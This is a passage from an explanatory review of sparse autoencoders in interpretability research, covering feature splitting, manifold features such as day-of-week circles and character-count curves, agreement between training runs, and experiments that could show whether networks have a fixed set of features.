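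Dorrell also tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small. No pair among about 3,700 latents broke it on text like the SAE's training data, but some pairs did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a latent for French loan words was so widely active on French text that it was active whenever a latent for "as" or "like" was. This made them a general latent and a specific one, a pair that an optimal dictionary for French text could not keep. An SAE trained on French would therefore have to divide the same network's activity differently.

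The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can pass them without being the best one, let alone the true one.

### Found or chosen?

These standards do not all lead to the same dictionary in the colour and shape example. The sparsity penalty favours nine latents, an L0 of 2 gives no reason to prefer nine to six, and description length can favour either, depending on the inputs. Agreement would have been some evidence that the dictionary contained the network's own features. Without it, the researcher has to choose a standard, and all three depend on how often features occur together in the data.

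But a defender of the finite-set reading can justify preferring six without appealing to taste. Suppose the SAE's training data contained no green triangles. A dictionary with latents for colours and shapes could still reconstruct one, just as the fifty variables in the animal network can describe a unicorn, but a dictionary of combinations would have no latent for it. If the network's activation vector for a green triangle is the sum of its directions for green and for triangle, the network is combining two features, however common green triangles are.

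The same test could also add some combinations to the list, such as "the" in physics, if the network treats them differently from the sum of their parts. The list would then depend on the network and not on the SAE's settings, as the finite-set reading requires. It would have a definite length only if nearly all departures from the sum were either large or negligible.

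## What happens if a feature is continuous?

So far we have mostly treated a feature as a single direction that is either absent or present with some strength. But some things a language model has to represent, such as the time of year, vary continuously. If the network stores such values on a manifold, an SAE has to cover a curve or surface with straight directions. Bricken and colleagues speculated in 2023 that manifolds might explain continued splitting, and researchers have since found manifolds in several language models.

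### The days of the week

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) give one of the clearest examples in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They grouped the latents of an SAE by the similarity of their directions, rebuilt activation vectors from one group at a time, and looked at the shapes the resulting points formed. In GPT-2 small, the points from one group formed a ring with the days of the week in order. Other groups produced similar shapes for the months and the years of the twentieth century.

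A two-dimensional shape could still be two ordinary features seen together, so the researchers call a feature irreducible only if no rotation or shift separates it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts of a location, while dog breeds are alternatives that never occur together. The two coordinates of a point on a circle are not independent, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. Real data never fit this definition exactly, so the researchers scored how closely each group fit it. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th.

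They also tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. They then moved the activation vector to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the vector to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it got only 8 of the 49 questions about days right, about what guessing would give, so finding a circle is not enough to show that a model can calculate with it.

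### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies a continuous feature in a larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives only tokens.

The researchers found ten latents that each covered a range of character counts. For example, one was active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. At most counts, two latents were active. The researchers also averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. These averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variance. Sums of the ten latents followed this curve closely. Replacing the part of the vector in those six dimensions with the average for a different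 count changed whether Haiku predicted a line break.

The curve also makes the next step of the computation easier to describe. An attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, rotates the curve so that each character count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The head then responds when the end of the line is near, whatever the width. Described in terms of latents, the same step involves many separate interactions between ranges of counts and ranges of widths. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra detail a "complexity tax".

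Even so, the researchers found the mechanism by using the latents, after an attempt without them had made little progress. Which description was better depended on the purpose, as the interest-relative reading would predict. But the two descriptions don't conflict, since a position on the curve corresponds closely to a set of latent strengths.

### How many latents does a circle need?

Suppose the activation vectors are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and a dictionary has n evenly spaced directions in the same plane. If only one latent can be active, the best choice is the one nearest in direction. If the angle between the vector and that latent is θ, the smallest possible squared error is sin²θ. Averaging over the circle gives

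mean squared error = 1/2 − (n / 4π) sin(2π / n)

Each doubling of n cuts the error to about a quarter, but the error never reaches zero, so there is no correct number of latents for the circle.

If two latents can be active at once, four directions (up, down, left and right) are enough to reconstruct every point exactly. But the usual penalty on summed strengths still favors a larger dictionary, because a point halfway between up and right, like a blue square, has a lower penalty when it gets its own latent.

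| Latents | Mean squared error, one active | Average summed strength, two active and no error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 | 1.273 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 1.055 |
| 16 | 0.013 | 1.013 |
| 32 | 0.003 | 1.003 |

The gains soon become small. Going from 32 to 64 latents lowers the summed strength by less than 0.3 per cent. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on a circle, the loss kept falling until the dictionary had dozens of latents, then levelled off.

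### Features with more dimensions

The numbers get much larger when a feature has more than two dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider a feature whose vectors have length t and fill a patch of a sphere in d dimensions. If the SAE can use at most k latents for it at a time, and k is less than d, then keeping every error below ε takes at least

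C × (t / ε)^((d − k) / k)

latents, where C depends on d, k and the size of the patch. Suppose we want errors below a tenth of the vector's length and allow one active latent. Leaving C aside, the formula gives 10 for two dimensions, 100 for three and 100,000 for six. Allowing two active latents reduces the last figure to 100. With six, the SAE needs only a pair of opposite directions for each dimension, or twelve latents in all. The exponential growth therefore occurs only when the SAE has fewer active latents to spend on the feature than the feature has dimensions.

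The bound also assumes that the feature fills all the dimensions it spans. The character-count curve twists through six dimensions but is itself one-dimensional. If only one latent is active at a time, halving the largest error on a curve takes only about twice as many latents, however many dimensions the curve spans.

Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that splitting can lower the usual loss even when a few latents could represent the feature. Suppose a dictionary has one direction for each dimension of the feature, all at right angles. The sparsity penalty makes the best strengths slightly too small, which leaves a small error along each direction. Adding any latent that points between these directions lowers the average loss, provided that λ is not too large, because the latent can reduce several of the errors at once and this outweighs the extra penalty. The proof assumes that the SAE finds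 the best strengths for every vector, which a real encoder may not do, and it does not cover TopK SAEs.

But the researchers also ran TopK SAEs on artificial data, where the number of active latents (L0) made a large difference. For features with 16 dimensions, about 32 latents accounted for most of the reconstruction when L0 was 64. When L0 was 32, the reconstruction was spread across about 647 latents and was worse. Features with four dimensions used about eight latents at both settings. When L0 was high enough, the SAE used about two latents per dimension. An L0 that is too low may therefore split continuous features as well as produce composite latents.

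### Can one manifold use up a dictionary?

If an SAE keeps adding latents to common manifolds, it may never reach rarer features. Michaud and colleagues use their model of SAE scaling to work out when this would happen. The frequency of the i-th most common feature is again proportional to i^−(1+α). For manifolds, they assume that the loss on a feature with n latents falls gradually, as n^−β. If β is small, the loss on a manifold can keep falling slowly even after the SAE has added a very large number of latents to it.

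The total loss is lowest when moving a latent from one feature to another would no longer help. One more latent on feature i lowers the loss by an amount proportional to its frequency times n_i^−(1+β). Setting these gains equal across features gives

n_i ∝ i^−(1+α)/(1+β)

If α is smaller than β, the number of latents per feature falls slowly down the list. The number of features with at least one latent, D(N), then grows in proportion to the dictionary's width N. If β is smaller than α, the most common features take most of the latents, and

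D(N) ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

For example, if α is 0.5 and β is 0.05, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only about five times as many features.

In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold, α was 0.5 and β was much smaller. An SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features, so about 97 million latents went to the manifold. At this α, the manifold appears about five billion times as often as the three-millionth most common feature, so a tiny improvement on the manifold reduces the loss more than a latent for that feature would. If real SAEs behaved like this, we could infer almost nothing from their widths about how many features a network has.

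A circle would not cause this problem. With one active latent, the error on a circle falls roughly as n^−2, so β is 2, far above any of the estimates of α. On a surface with D dimensions, the patches shrink more slowly, and the same reasoning gives a β of 2/D, which is below 0.5 only if D is more than 4. The trained SAEs improved even more slowly. On spheres with six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05, which is probably so low in part because their loss included a sparsity penalty that tiling can't remove.

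But endless splitting doesn't mean that an SAE has stopped finding new features. If every feature were a circle with a β of 2, and α were 0.5, a dictionary 100 times as wide would have about ten times as many latents for each circle the smaller one had found. It would also find about 100 times as many features.

### Do trained dictionaries tile manifolds?

Michaud and colleagues found a reason to doubt that real SAEs keep adding latents to the same manifold. When they trained SAEs on artificial points that varied in both direction and distance from the centre, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. Real features seem to vary this way too. In the day and month circles, distance from the centre reflects how strongly the feature is present, so Engels and colleagues suggest treating the whole shape as a cone.

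This is probably because latents in these SAEs have a fixed cut-off. Suppose a latent is active when a vector's component along a certain direction is more than 0.9. It is then active within 26 degrees of that direction for vectors of length 1, within 63 degrees for vectors of length 2, and never for vectors of length 0.5. The latent therefore can't pick out the same narrow range of directions at every intensity. A TopK SAE keeps the strongest latents without a fixed cut-off, so this result may not apply to it.

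If many latents tile a small manifold, some of their directions should be almost parallel. Michaud and colleagues looked for such latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and found few. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. But in the one SAE they examined closely, all of these neighbours were dead. Many of the live latents in these pairs were active on single digits or letters. They wonder whether the SAE had started to tile a manifold, and then a latent died after coming too close to another. An SAE for the image model Inception-v1 had many more nearly parallel latents, though these could be duplicates.

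This test can detect only very dense tiling. On a circle, neighbouring latents do not reach a similarity of 0.97 until there are 26 of them, so the test could easily miss a manifold covered by ten latents. A sphere in seven dimensions can hold more than 25,000 latents with no two that similar. Manifolds with many dimensions are also the most likely to use up a dictionary, so finding few parallel latents in Gemma Scope is only weak evidence against the problem.

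Gurnee and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing the character-count latents in dictionaries of three sizes. The latents covered very similar ranges in all three, and they concluded that the tiling does not keep getting finer in this case. This is better evidence than the similarity test because it examines a manifold that the model is known to use, although it covers only one. There was still some splitting, but along a different variable. Three latents covered roughly the same range of 20 to 45 characters, but one was active at all line widths, another was more active on long lines, and the third was more active near the end of the line. The model needs the line width for its prediction, so these latents may mark real distinctions.

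Other SAEs seem to fall between tiling and an efficient description. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways an SAE can capture a manifold. A small group of latents can span the whole shape, or many latents can each cover a small region. In practice, they found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of this work by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of a temperature manifold, where one latent is active at the end for cold weather and another at the end for extreme heat. In general, the latents' regions differ in size and overlap.

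Dilution makes it hard to infer anything about a manifold from the number of latents that represent it, even if that number eventually stops growing. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether manifolds take up many of the latents in real SAEs, because nobody knows α or the shapes of most real features.

### A finite set of manifolds

A defender of the finite-set reading can still say that the true features are the manifolds, however many latents cover each one. On this view, the network still determines a finite set of features, and that set does not depend on the SAE's settings.

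The defender has to give up the claim that wider dictionaries come closer to the true set. A wider dictionary might approximate the circle of months more accurately, but it would also split the circle among more latents, and researchers would need another method to group those latents. Goodfire clusters latents by statistical patterns in when they are active, and has recovered several manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B this way.

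Dalili and Mahdavi instead made a group of directions the basic unit of the SAE. Their subspace-aware SAE for GPT-2 small has 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active on each token. The loss penalises the number of dimensions a group uses, but not the number of active directions within it. This removes the usual reward for splitting.

To test whether these groups capture whole features, the researchers used one group for each of ten families of concepts, such as months, colours and countries, to predict which member of the family appeared in the text. The predictions were right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the best ordinary SAE, which could use up to six latents. This suggests that some splitting happens because ordinary SAEs have to represent features with several dimensions using single directions. The new SAE did slightly worse at preserving GPT-2's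 predictions, and automated explanations of its groups were somewhat less accurate.

But the groups do not provide a clear list of manifolds. In an SAE of this kind for Mistral 7B, one group contained a complete ring of months, but eight groups responded to month names, compared with 77 latents in an ordinary SAE. In GPT-2, one group responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. We could call this one feature for time or four features. With groups, researchers no longer have to find the right number of latents for a circle, but they have to choose a group size. Reducing it from six directions to two raised the absorption rate for families of concepts from 24 to 43 per cent.

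The dimensions of a manifold are not always clear. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that the months form a circle in two dimensions and a wave in a third. Variation in intensity adds another dimension, and the character-count curve might be part of a surface that also represents line width. At the extreme, we could call the entire set of activation vectors one manifold. So the claim that a network has a finite set of manifolds is informative only if there is a rule for separating one from another.

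Engels and colleagues' definition of irreducible features is a good candidate because it does not refer to anyone's purposes. However, it depends on the statistics of the inputs, not on what the network does with them, and in practice it gives a score instead of a yes or no. The definition would produce a definite list of features if the scores fell into two well-separated groups. The circles in GPT-2 scored highly, but the researchers found few other multi-dimensional features they could interpret and were unsure whether they had missed some or few existed.

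### Continuous, or many similar features?

Some people doubt that there is a real difference between a continuous feature and many similar discrete ones. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gives two possible explanations of splitting in *a list of 45 mech interp project ideas from apollo research*. An SAE may be cutting a continuous feature into pieces, or separating many discrete features that have similar causes and effects. A reader replied that these explanations are not different, because limited numerical precision makes every feature discrete, but rounding makes so little difference that every feature is also approximately continuous. Bricken and colleagues likewise note that the possible mixtures of several correlated features can form a manifold.

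The reply is correct if the discrete features are close enough together. Nobody could tell a continuous circle from a billion evenly spaced points, but we can tell it from seven. If a network had seven separate features for the days, the activation vectors should cluster in seven places, and an eighth latent should add little. If the feature were continuous, the vectors could fall anywhere on the circle, and moving a vector gradually from one day to the next should change the model's predictions gradually.

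The evidence on the days of the week is mixed. In ordinary text, the vectors cluster at seven points, with almost nothing between them. But when Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very late on Monday", the vectors moved towards Tuesday, and with "very early on Monday" they moved towards Sunday. The network can therefore represent times between the seven points, even if most text does not require it.

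The researchers also moved Mistral's activation vector to many positions in and around the circle, and found that the model's preferred answer depended mainly on the angle. This does not show whether the change from one day to the next is gradual, because recording only the preferred answer out of seven divides the circle into sectors either way. The probabilities of all seven answers would be more informative.

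Haiku represents character counts as a continuous quantity, even though the counts themselves are whole numbers. When Gurnee and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the count from Haiku's activation vectors, the typical error was about five characters. The vectors for neighbouring counts evidently overlap, so a list of 150 separate features, one for each count from 1 to 150, would poorly describe what the model represents.

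The character-count latents covered nearly the same ranges in all three dictionaries, even though an SAE could cut a continuous curve anywhere. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line, where the count is near zero, anchors the tiling. A circle has no such starting point, so its latents may be free to shift. The character-count example shows that an SAE can repeatedly make the same divisions in a feature that has no boundaries there, so stable latents don't show that a feature is discrete.

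## Do separate training runs find the same features?

SAE training starts from random values, so repeating it with a new seed produces a new dictionary. If the network has a fixed set of features and SAEs find them, the two dictionaries should contain the same directions in a different order. A dictionary much narrower than this set must leave out most of the features, and two runs can leave out different ones, so agreement should increase as width approaches the size of the set.

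Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested this on artificial data by pairing the latents of two SAEs one to one and averaging the cosine similarities of the pairs. With 80 latents for 800 planted features, two runs scored 0.60. In a smaller experiment with 16 latents for 16 features, runs scored about 0.97. With 160 latents for 80 features, they scored only 0.77, although each dictionary matched the planted features closely. The researchers attribute the lower score to runs learning different latents when several could match the same feature about equally well. Surplus latents that never moved far from their random starting values would also lower the score. Under either explanation, if the set of features is finite, agreement should rise until the number of latents matches the number of features, then fall.

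### How much do runs agree?

Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer networks from different random seeds, and an SAE on each. For each latent in one SAE, they found the latent in the other whose activity on the same text was most similar. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The SAEs therefore found structure that the two networks share and that is harder to see in their neurons. But both networks learned from the same kind of text, so this structure could reflect regularities in the text. A correlation of 0.72 also means that the matching latent accounts for only about half the variance in a latent's activity.

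In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same text in the same order. Paulo and Belrose then matched latents between the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

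By this test, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. Chance does not explain these matches, because a random direction's best match among 32,768 others in 768 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.15. But many of the unmatched latents were also interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

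Other studies report much higher agreement. For example, 94 per cent of latents matched between Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs of the same width. Paulo and Belrose suggest that such results are higher because the dictionaries were narrower and the SAEs used an L1 penalty (a penalty on summed strengths) instead of TopK. But Song and colleagues reported a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M itself. Part of the gap between that score and 42 per cent comes from the measures, because 0.80 is an average similarity and 42 per cent is the share of latents that pass a strict test. Song and colleagues also used SAEs half as wide and chose the training settings that gave the most agreement.

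Some researchers argue for reporting agreement between runs as routinely as reconstruction error. Explaining thousands of latents takes a lot of work, and if the next run produces different latents, researchers have to redo much of it. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also recommends reporting stability across seeds, but advises treating an SAE's latents as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the true features.

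### Does agreement rise with width?

On Pythia 160M, the share of latents that separate runs had in common fell as dictionaries grew, and Paulo and Belrose concluded that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale". Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a more mixed pattern. They call a latent stable if at least 95 per cent of other runs contain a latent with a similar direction, and unstable if at most 5 per cent do. They studied three layers in each of three language models, at widths from 16,384 to 65,536. From the narrowest dictionary to the widest, the stable share rose in two of the nine layers and fell in seven. It rose from 42 to 63 per cent in one layer of Pythia and fell from 68 to 51 per cent in one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

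This decline would be unexpected if these dictionaries were approaching a complete list of features. But wider dictionaries need more training, and Paulo and Belrose found that agreement increases with training time, so undertraining could explain some of the decline.

A long list of rare features could also explain why agreement falls as dictionaries get wider. Suppose every run finds the same 10,000 common features and fills the rest of its dictionary at random from a million rare ones. Two dictionaries would then share 63 per cent of their latents at a width of 16,000, 33 per cent at 32,000 and 19 per cent at 130,000. Agreement would rise again only in much wider dictionaries, reaching 50 per cent at 500,000. A decline over the widths researchers have compared is therefore compatible with a finite set of features.

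Some latents evidently reappear in almost every training run, and others hardly ever do. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and found that about 35 per cent of latents appeared in only one. If every latent had the same 42 per cent chance of appearing in any other run, only about 1 per cent would be missing from all eight other runs.

### What do the unstable latents represent?

To find out which latents reappear, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. About half the latents were stable and about a tenth were unstable. Automated explanations of the stable latents often mentioned phrases, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Explanations of the unstable ones more often mentioned fragments of words, such as "Tro" at the start of a word. Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstructions and GPT-2's predictions much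 less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents.

Unstable latents were active less often than stable ones, on average about once in 550 tokens compared with about once in 230. The average for unstable latents could include many rarer ones, but a pattern that appears every few hundred tokens is too common for a run to miss by chance. More likely, each run divides up word fragments differently.

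The directions of the unstable latents partly support this explanation. The individual latents did not reappear, but those from different runs spanned closely matching spaces. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 planted features, of which 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the latents for the 20 had only about a one in four chance of reappearing, because many different sets of directions can cover a plane. The experiment contained a finite set of features, so disagreement between runs does not refute the finite-set reading. However, a continuous feature that fills the plane could produce the same disagreement, and comparing runs would not let us determine which of the two the network had.

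GPT-2 matches the planted example only loosely. By the researchers' measure, the unstable latents in GPT-2 spread over roughly 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, far more than the two dimensions of a plane. The stable latents spread over about 620. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent arises as it does in the planted example.

Poor optimisation is another possible cause. The SAE loss has many local optima (solutions that no small change can improve), and Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to them. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8 per cent.

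A better training method may do more to make runs agree. In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung constrain each latent's encoder weights to fit its decoder direction, and they report more agreement between runs on Gemma 2 2B. They also report better reconstruction, which suggests that at least some of the disagreement arose because the SAEs had not found the best available solution.

### Agreement that comes from the method

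Researchers can also make training runs agree more without bringing the dictionary any closer to the network's features. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) developed an SAE for image models that keeps its directions close to weighted averages of representative data points. They reported more stable dictionaries than those of ordinary SAEs, with latents for things such as rabbits' ears, faces and paws.

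Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute this stability to how the dictionaries were initialized. Each run used the representative points as its initial dictionary, and those points came from a clustering method that gave the same clusters every time, so the dictionaries were identical before training began.

To separate the two influences, Brzozowski and Chung measured the distance between pairs of trained dictionaries, where 0 means that all directions match. On pictures of rabbits, the distance was 0.43 for ordinary SAEs with random starts, 0.24 for archetypal SAEs, and 0.07 for ordinary SAEs that started from the same clusters. On Pythia 160M, they also gave archetypal SAEs random starts. Over 50 million tokens, the distance fell from 0.88 to 0.35, while for ordinary SAEs it fell to 0.17. These results explain the original one without assuming that the archetypal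 design has any special tendency to converge. However, the experiments covered one class of image and one layer of one language model, and other settings might favour the archetypal design.

Agreement between training runs is evidence about the network only if the runs start from different initializations and converge on the same features. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Gemma Scope team that every SAE in that collection started from the same seed, so similarities between those SAEs may partly reflect the shared seed.

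SAE design also makes a large difference. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found almost no unstable latents in SAEs with an L1 penalty, but these SAEs captured 83 per cent of the variance at a sparsity where TopK SAEs captured 89. Song and colleagues instead found that TopK SAEs agreed more across runs than L1 SAEs did. Researchers have not settled this conflict, though differences in the number of dead latents may explain part of it.

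Among TopK SAEs, agreement fell as L0 rose, from 62 per cent of latents being stable at 32 active latents per token to 50 per cent at 80. If GPT-2, like the models that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied, needs an L0 of around 200 to keep features apart, choosing L0 to maximise agreement would have led a researcher to a lower L0, where latents mix features more.

### When can an SAE recover the true features?

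Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which sparse data has only one possible dictionary. The main one is that no activation vector can be built in two different ways from k or fewer of the dictionary's directions. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem about two dictionaries of the same width that both meet this condition. If both reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of vectors exactly, with at most k active latents each, they must be identical except for the order and scale of their entries. The theorem's set contains

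k × (number of ways to choose k latents from the dictionary)²

vectors. For 16 latents with 3 active, that is 940,800. Song and colleagues used only 50,000 and still came close to full recovery, so the theorem asks for more than is necessary in practice. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, the formula gives about 10^363 vectors, which no researcher could collect. SAEs for language models do not reconstruct exactly either.

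The theorem also assumes a fixed width and k. In the colour and shape example, runs with nine latents and one active at a time could therefore all find the same nine combinations instead of the six features.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* does not assume that the number of features is known. Chen, Sheen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the shortest suitable list of features is essentially unique. Any longer list that meets the same conditions must split those features into narrower directions that add up to the originals. Their result therefore allows for feature splitting but treats the shortest list as the true one, which is the kind of clear rule the finite-set reading needs.

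The conditions are demanding. Each vector must contain only a few features, each feature must usually be reasonably strong when present, and the features' directions must be nearly at right angles. Features must also rarely occur together. With n features, the share of one feature's occurrences that include any given other feature must be far below 1/√n. This limit is about 6 per cent for 256 features, and in the researchers' simulations recovery dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached it. For a million features the limit is 0.1 per cent. A network with features for both "dog" and "greyhound" would break this condition, because "dog" would be present every time "greyhound" was.

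Chen and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of their training algorithm finds all the features. The proof assumes that feature directions are random, that features occur with roughly similar frequency and that the SAE is very wide. If each vector contains three equally strong features and each latent is active on 1 per cent of vectors, the proof requires about a million latents per feature, but three per feature were enough in their simulations. The proof ignores the way latents influence each other during training, which in practice makes several of them less likely to learn the same feature.

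Recovery fails most clearly when two features always occur together in the same proportion. The activation vectors then contain only their sum, so no method that works from activations alone can separate them, even if their directions are at right angles. An experimenter would have to check whether later parts of the network respond differently to each direction.

If the proportion varies, but neither feature is ever more than twice as strong as the other, all the vectors lie between 27 and 63 degrees from A's direction. Any two directions in the same plane that enclose this range can reconstruct them exactly. The sum of the strengths is smallest when the two directions lie along the edges of the range, 37 degrees apart. An SAE with an L1 penalty and two latents for the pair should therefore tend to learn directions near those edges, whatever its seed. Separate runs would then find the same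 two directions, but these would differ from the ones the network uses for the two features.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Another way to test what latents describe is to train SAEs on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, and in another they used the weights from before training. A language model then wrote an explanation of each latent and tried to use it to pick out the tokens on which the latent was active.

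In many settings, the explanations worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in their one-layer network. Heap and colleagues also gave a trained model a new random starting vector each time a token appeared, and the explanations then did little better than chance. Giving each token a consistent starting vector was evidently enough to produce latents that are easy to explain, even if the network had learned nothing about the tokens.

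In trained networks, latents in later layers tended to respond to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract things, while latents in random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens. An easily explained latent for a single word may therefore reflect only the text. A latent that responds to many different expressions of one idea is better evidence of something the network learned.

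Agreement between runs distinguishes a trained model from a random one better than explanation scores do. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with random weights, using the same text and procedure as for the trained GPT-2. Many latents still had good explanations, but few reappeared from run to run, whereas SAEs on the trained GPT-2 had a large stable group. The text and the SAE's training method alone therefore cannot account for the stable latents, and something that GPT-2 acquired in training must contribute to them.

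Even so, a stable latent may not be one of the network's own units. With A and B, the activations limit the possible directions and the sparsity penalty selects among them, so runs could agree on a trained network, disagree on a random one, and still find the wrong directions. Gerasimov and colleagues also ran the control only with TopK, so it doesn't show how much of the much higher agreement among L1 SAEs would remain on a random network.

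Sometimes a broader property is stable across training runs even though the latents are not. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks trained to solve equations from physics. Matched latents from SAEs with different seeds had an average similarity of only about 0.35, but when the researchers retrained the underlying networks, a measure of how concentrated the causal effects were stayed much the same. These dictionaries could therefore give a repeatable answer about how localised a computation is, but not a repeatable list of the network's features.

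## Which observations would decide between the readings?

The two readings predict different results for at least five kinds of experiment. Researchers have run parts of several, usually to compare methods rather than to settle this question.

| Experiment | Prediction if the network has a fixed, finite set | Prediction if the grain depends on the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Change sibling latents one at a time | Their separate effects are either clear or negligible | The effects come in every size, with no gap |
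| Plant known features | A rule that finds the planted number also gives a stable number for real networks | The rule gives real networks no stable number |
| Estimate what repeated runs have missed | The estimate settles as runs and width increase | It keeps growing, or depends on what counts as a match |
| Decompose the weights | The units correspond to SAE latents | The units differ, though both descriptions are accurate |
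| Change the objective | The resulting lists fit into one list that stops growing | The combined list keeps growing, or describes the same activity several times |

### Do sibling latents have different effects?

Siblings are latents that replaced the same broader latent, such as those for "the" in different technical subjects. To compare them, a researcher adds each sibling's direction separately to the activation vectors for the same set of texts, runs the rest of the network and records how the scores of possible next tokens change.

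Finding different effects is not enough, since latents that merely combine "the" with different subjects would have them too. Let E(v) be the average change in the scores after adding a vector v. The useful quantity is

I = E(a + b) − E(a) − E(b)

where a is the direction for "the" and b is the direction for physics. If I is close to zero, the combination does nothing beyond what its parts do.

In a deep network, *I* will rarely be exactly zero because later layers are nonlinear, so the researcher needs a baseline, such as its value for unrelated pairs of latents. A clear gap between large and negligible values would support the finite-set reading. If the values were spread smoothly, the number of siblings that count as features would depend on where she set the cut-off. If some families of latents had a gap and others did not, neither reading would be right about the whole network.

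Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, approached the question by changing the SAE's training objective. They replaced the activation vector with the SAE's output, ran the rest of the network, and penalised any change in its predictions, along with the usual sparsity penalty. These end-to-end SAEs do not have to reconstruct the activation vector. A second version also penalises changes to the activations in later layers.

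They trained these SAEs and standard ones on GPT-2 small, each with 46,080 latents. Three of them harmed GPT-2's predictions by similar amounts:

| What the SAE had to preserve | Active latents per token | Live latents | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation vector | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

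The end-to-end SAEs also seemed to split less. Siblings tend to have similar directions, so Braun and colleagues measured each latent's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. The average was 0.17 lower in the SAE trained on predictions alone than in the standard one, and 0.04 lower in the other end-to-end SAE. This suggests that some distinctions in standard dictionaries help with reconstruction but have little effect on what the network does.

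The counts of live latents are not estimates of the number of features, because the researchers could reduce them for any type of SAE by raising the learning rate, with little loss in performance. Similarity is also an imperfect measure of splitting. The researchers report that within each type, similarity rose as the number of live latents fell, but one would expect it to fall if it simply tracked splitting. Because these results compare whole dictionaries, they do not establish whether any particular pair of siblings has separate effects.

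The requirement to preserve predictions is also too weak to determine a single list of features. Two SAEs trained on predictions alone from different seeds learned quite different latents, and they changed the activations in later layers much more than standard SAEs did. Adding a penalty for changing those activations made the two runs learn similar latents.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found a related problem with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate what a layer of neurons does to its input. Some transcoders trained on predictions increased the model's loss by only 0.18 under their training conditions, but by about 3 when their inputs contained errors from other transcoders. A dictionary can therefore preserve the network's output while computing it differently, so experiments on siblings should also record changes in later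 layers.

### Can any rule find a known number of features?

Experiments with planted features can test whether we would recognise a fixed set of features if a network had one. The researcher plants M features, trains dictionaries both narrower and wider than M, chooses a width by a rule that doesn't use M, and then compares that width with M. These experiments cannot show whether a real network has a fixed set, because the researcher has supplied the set.

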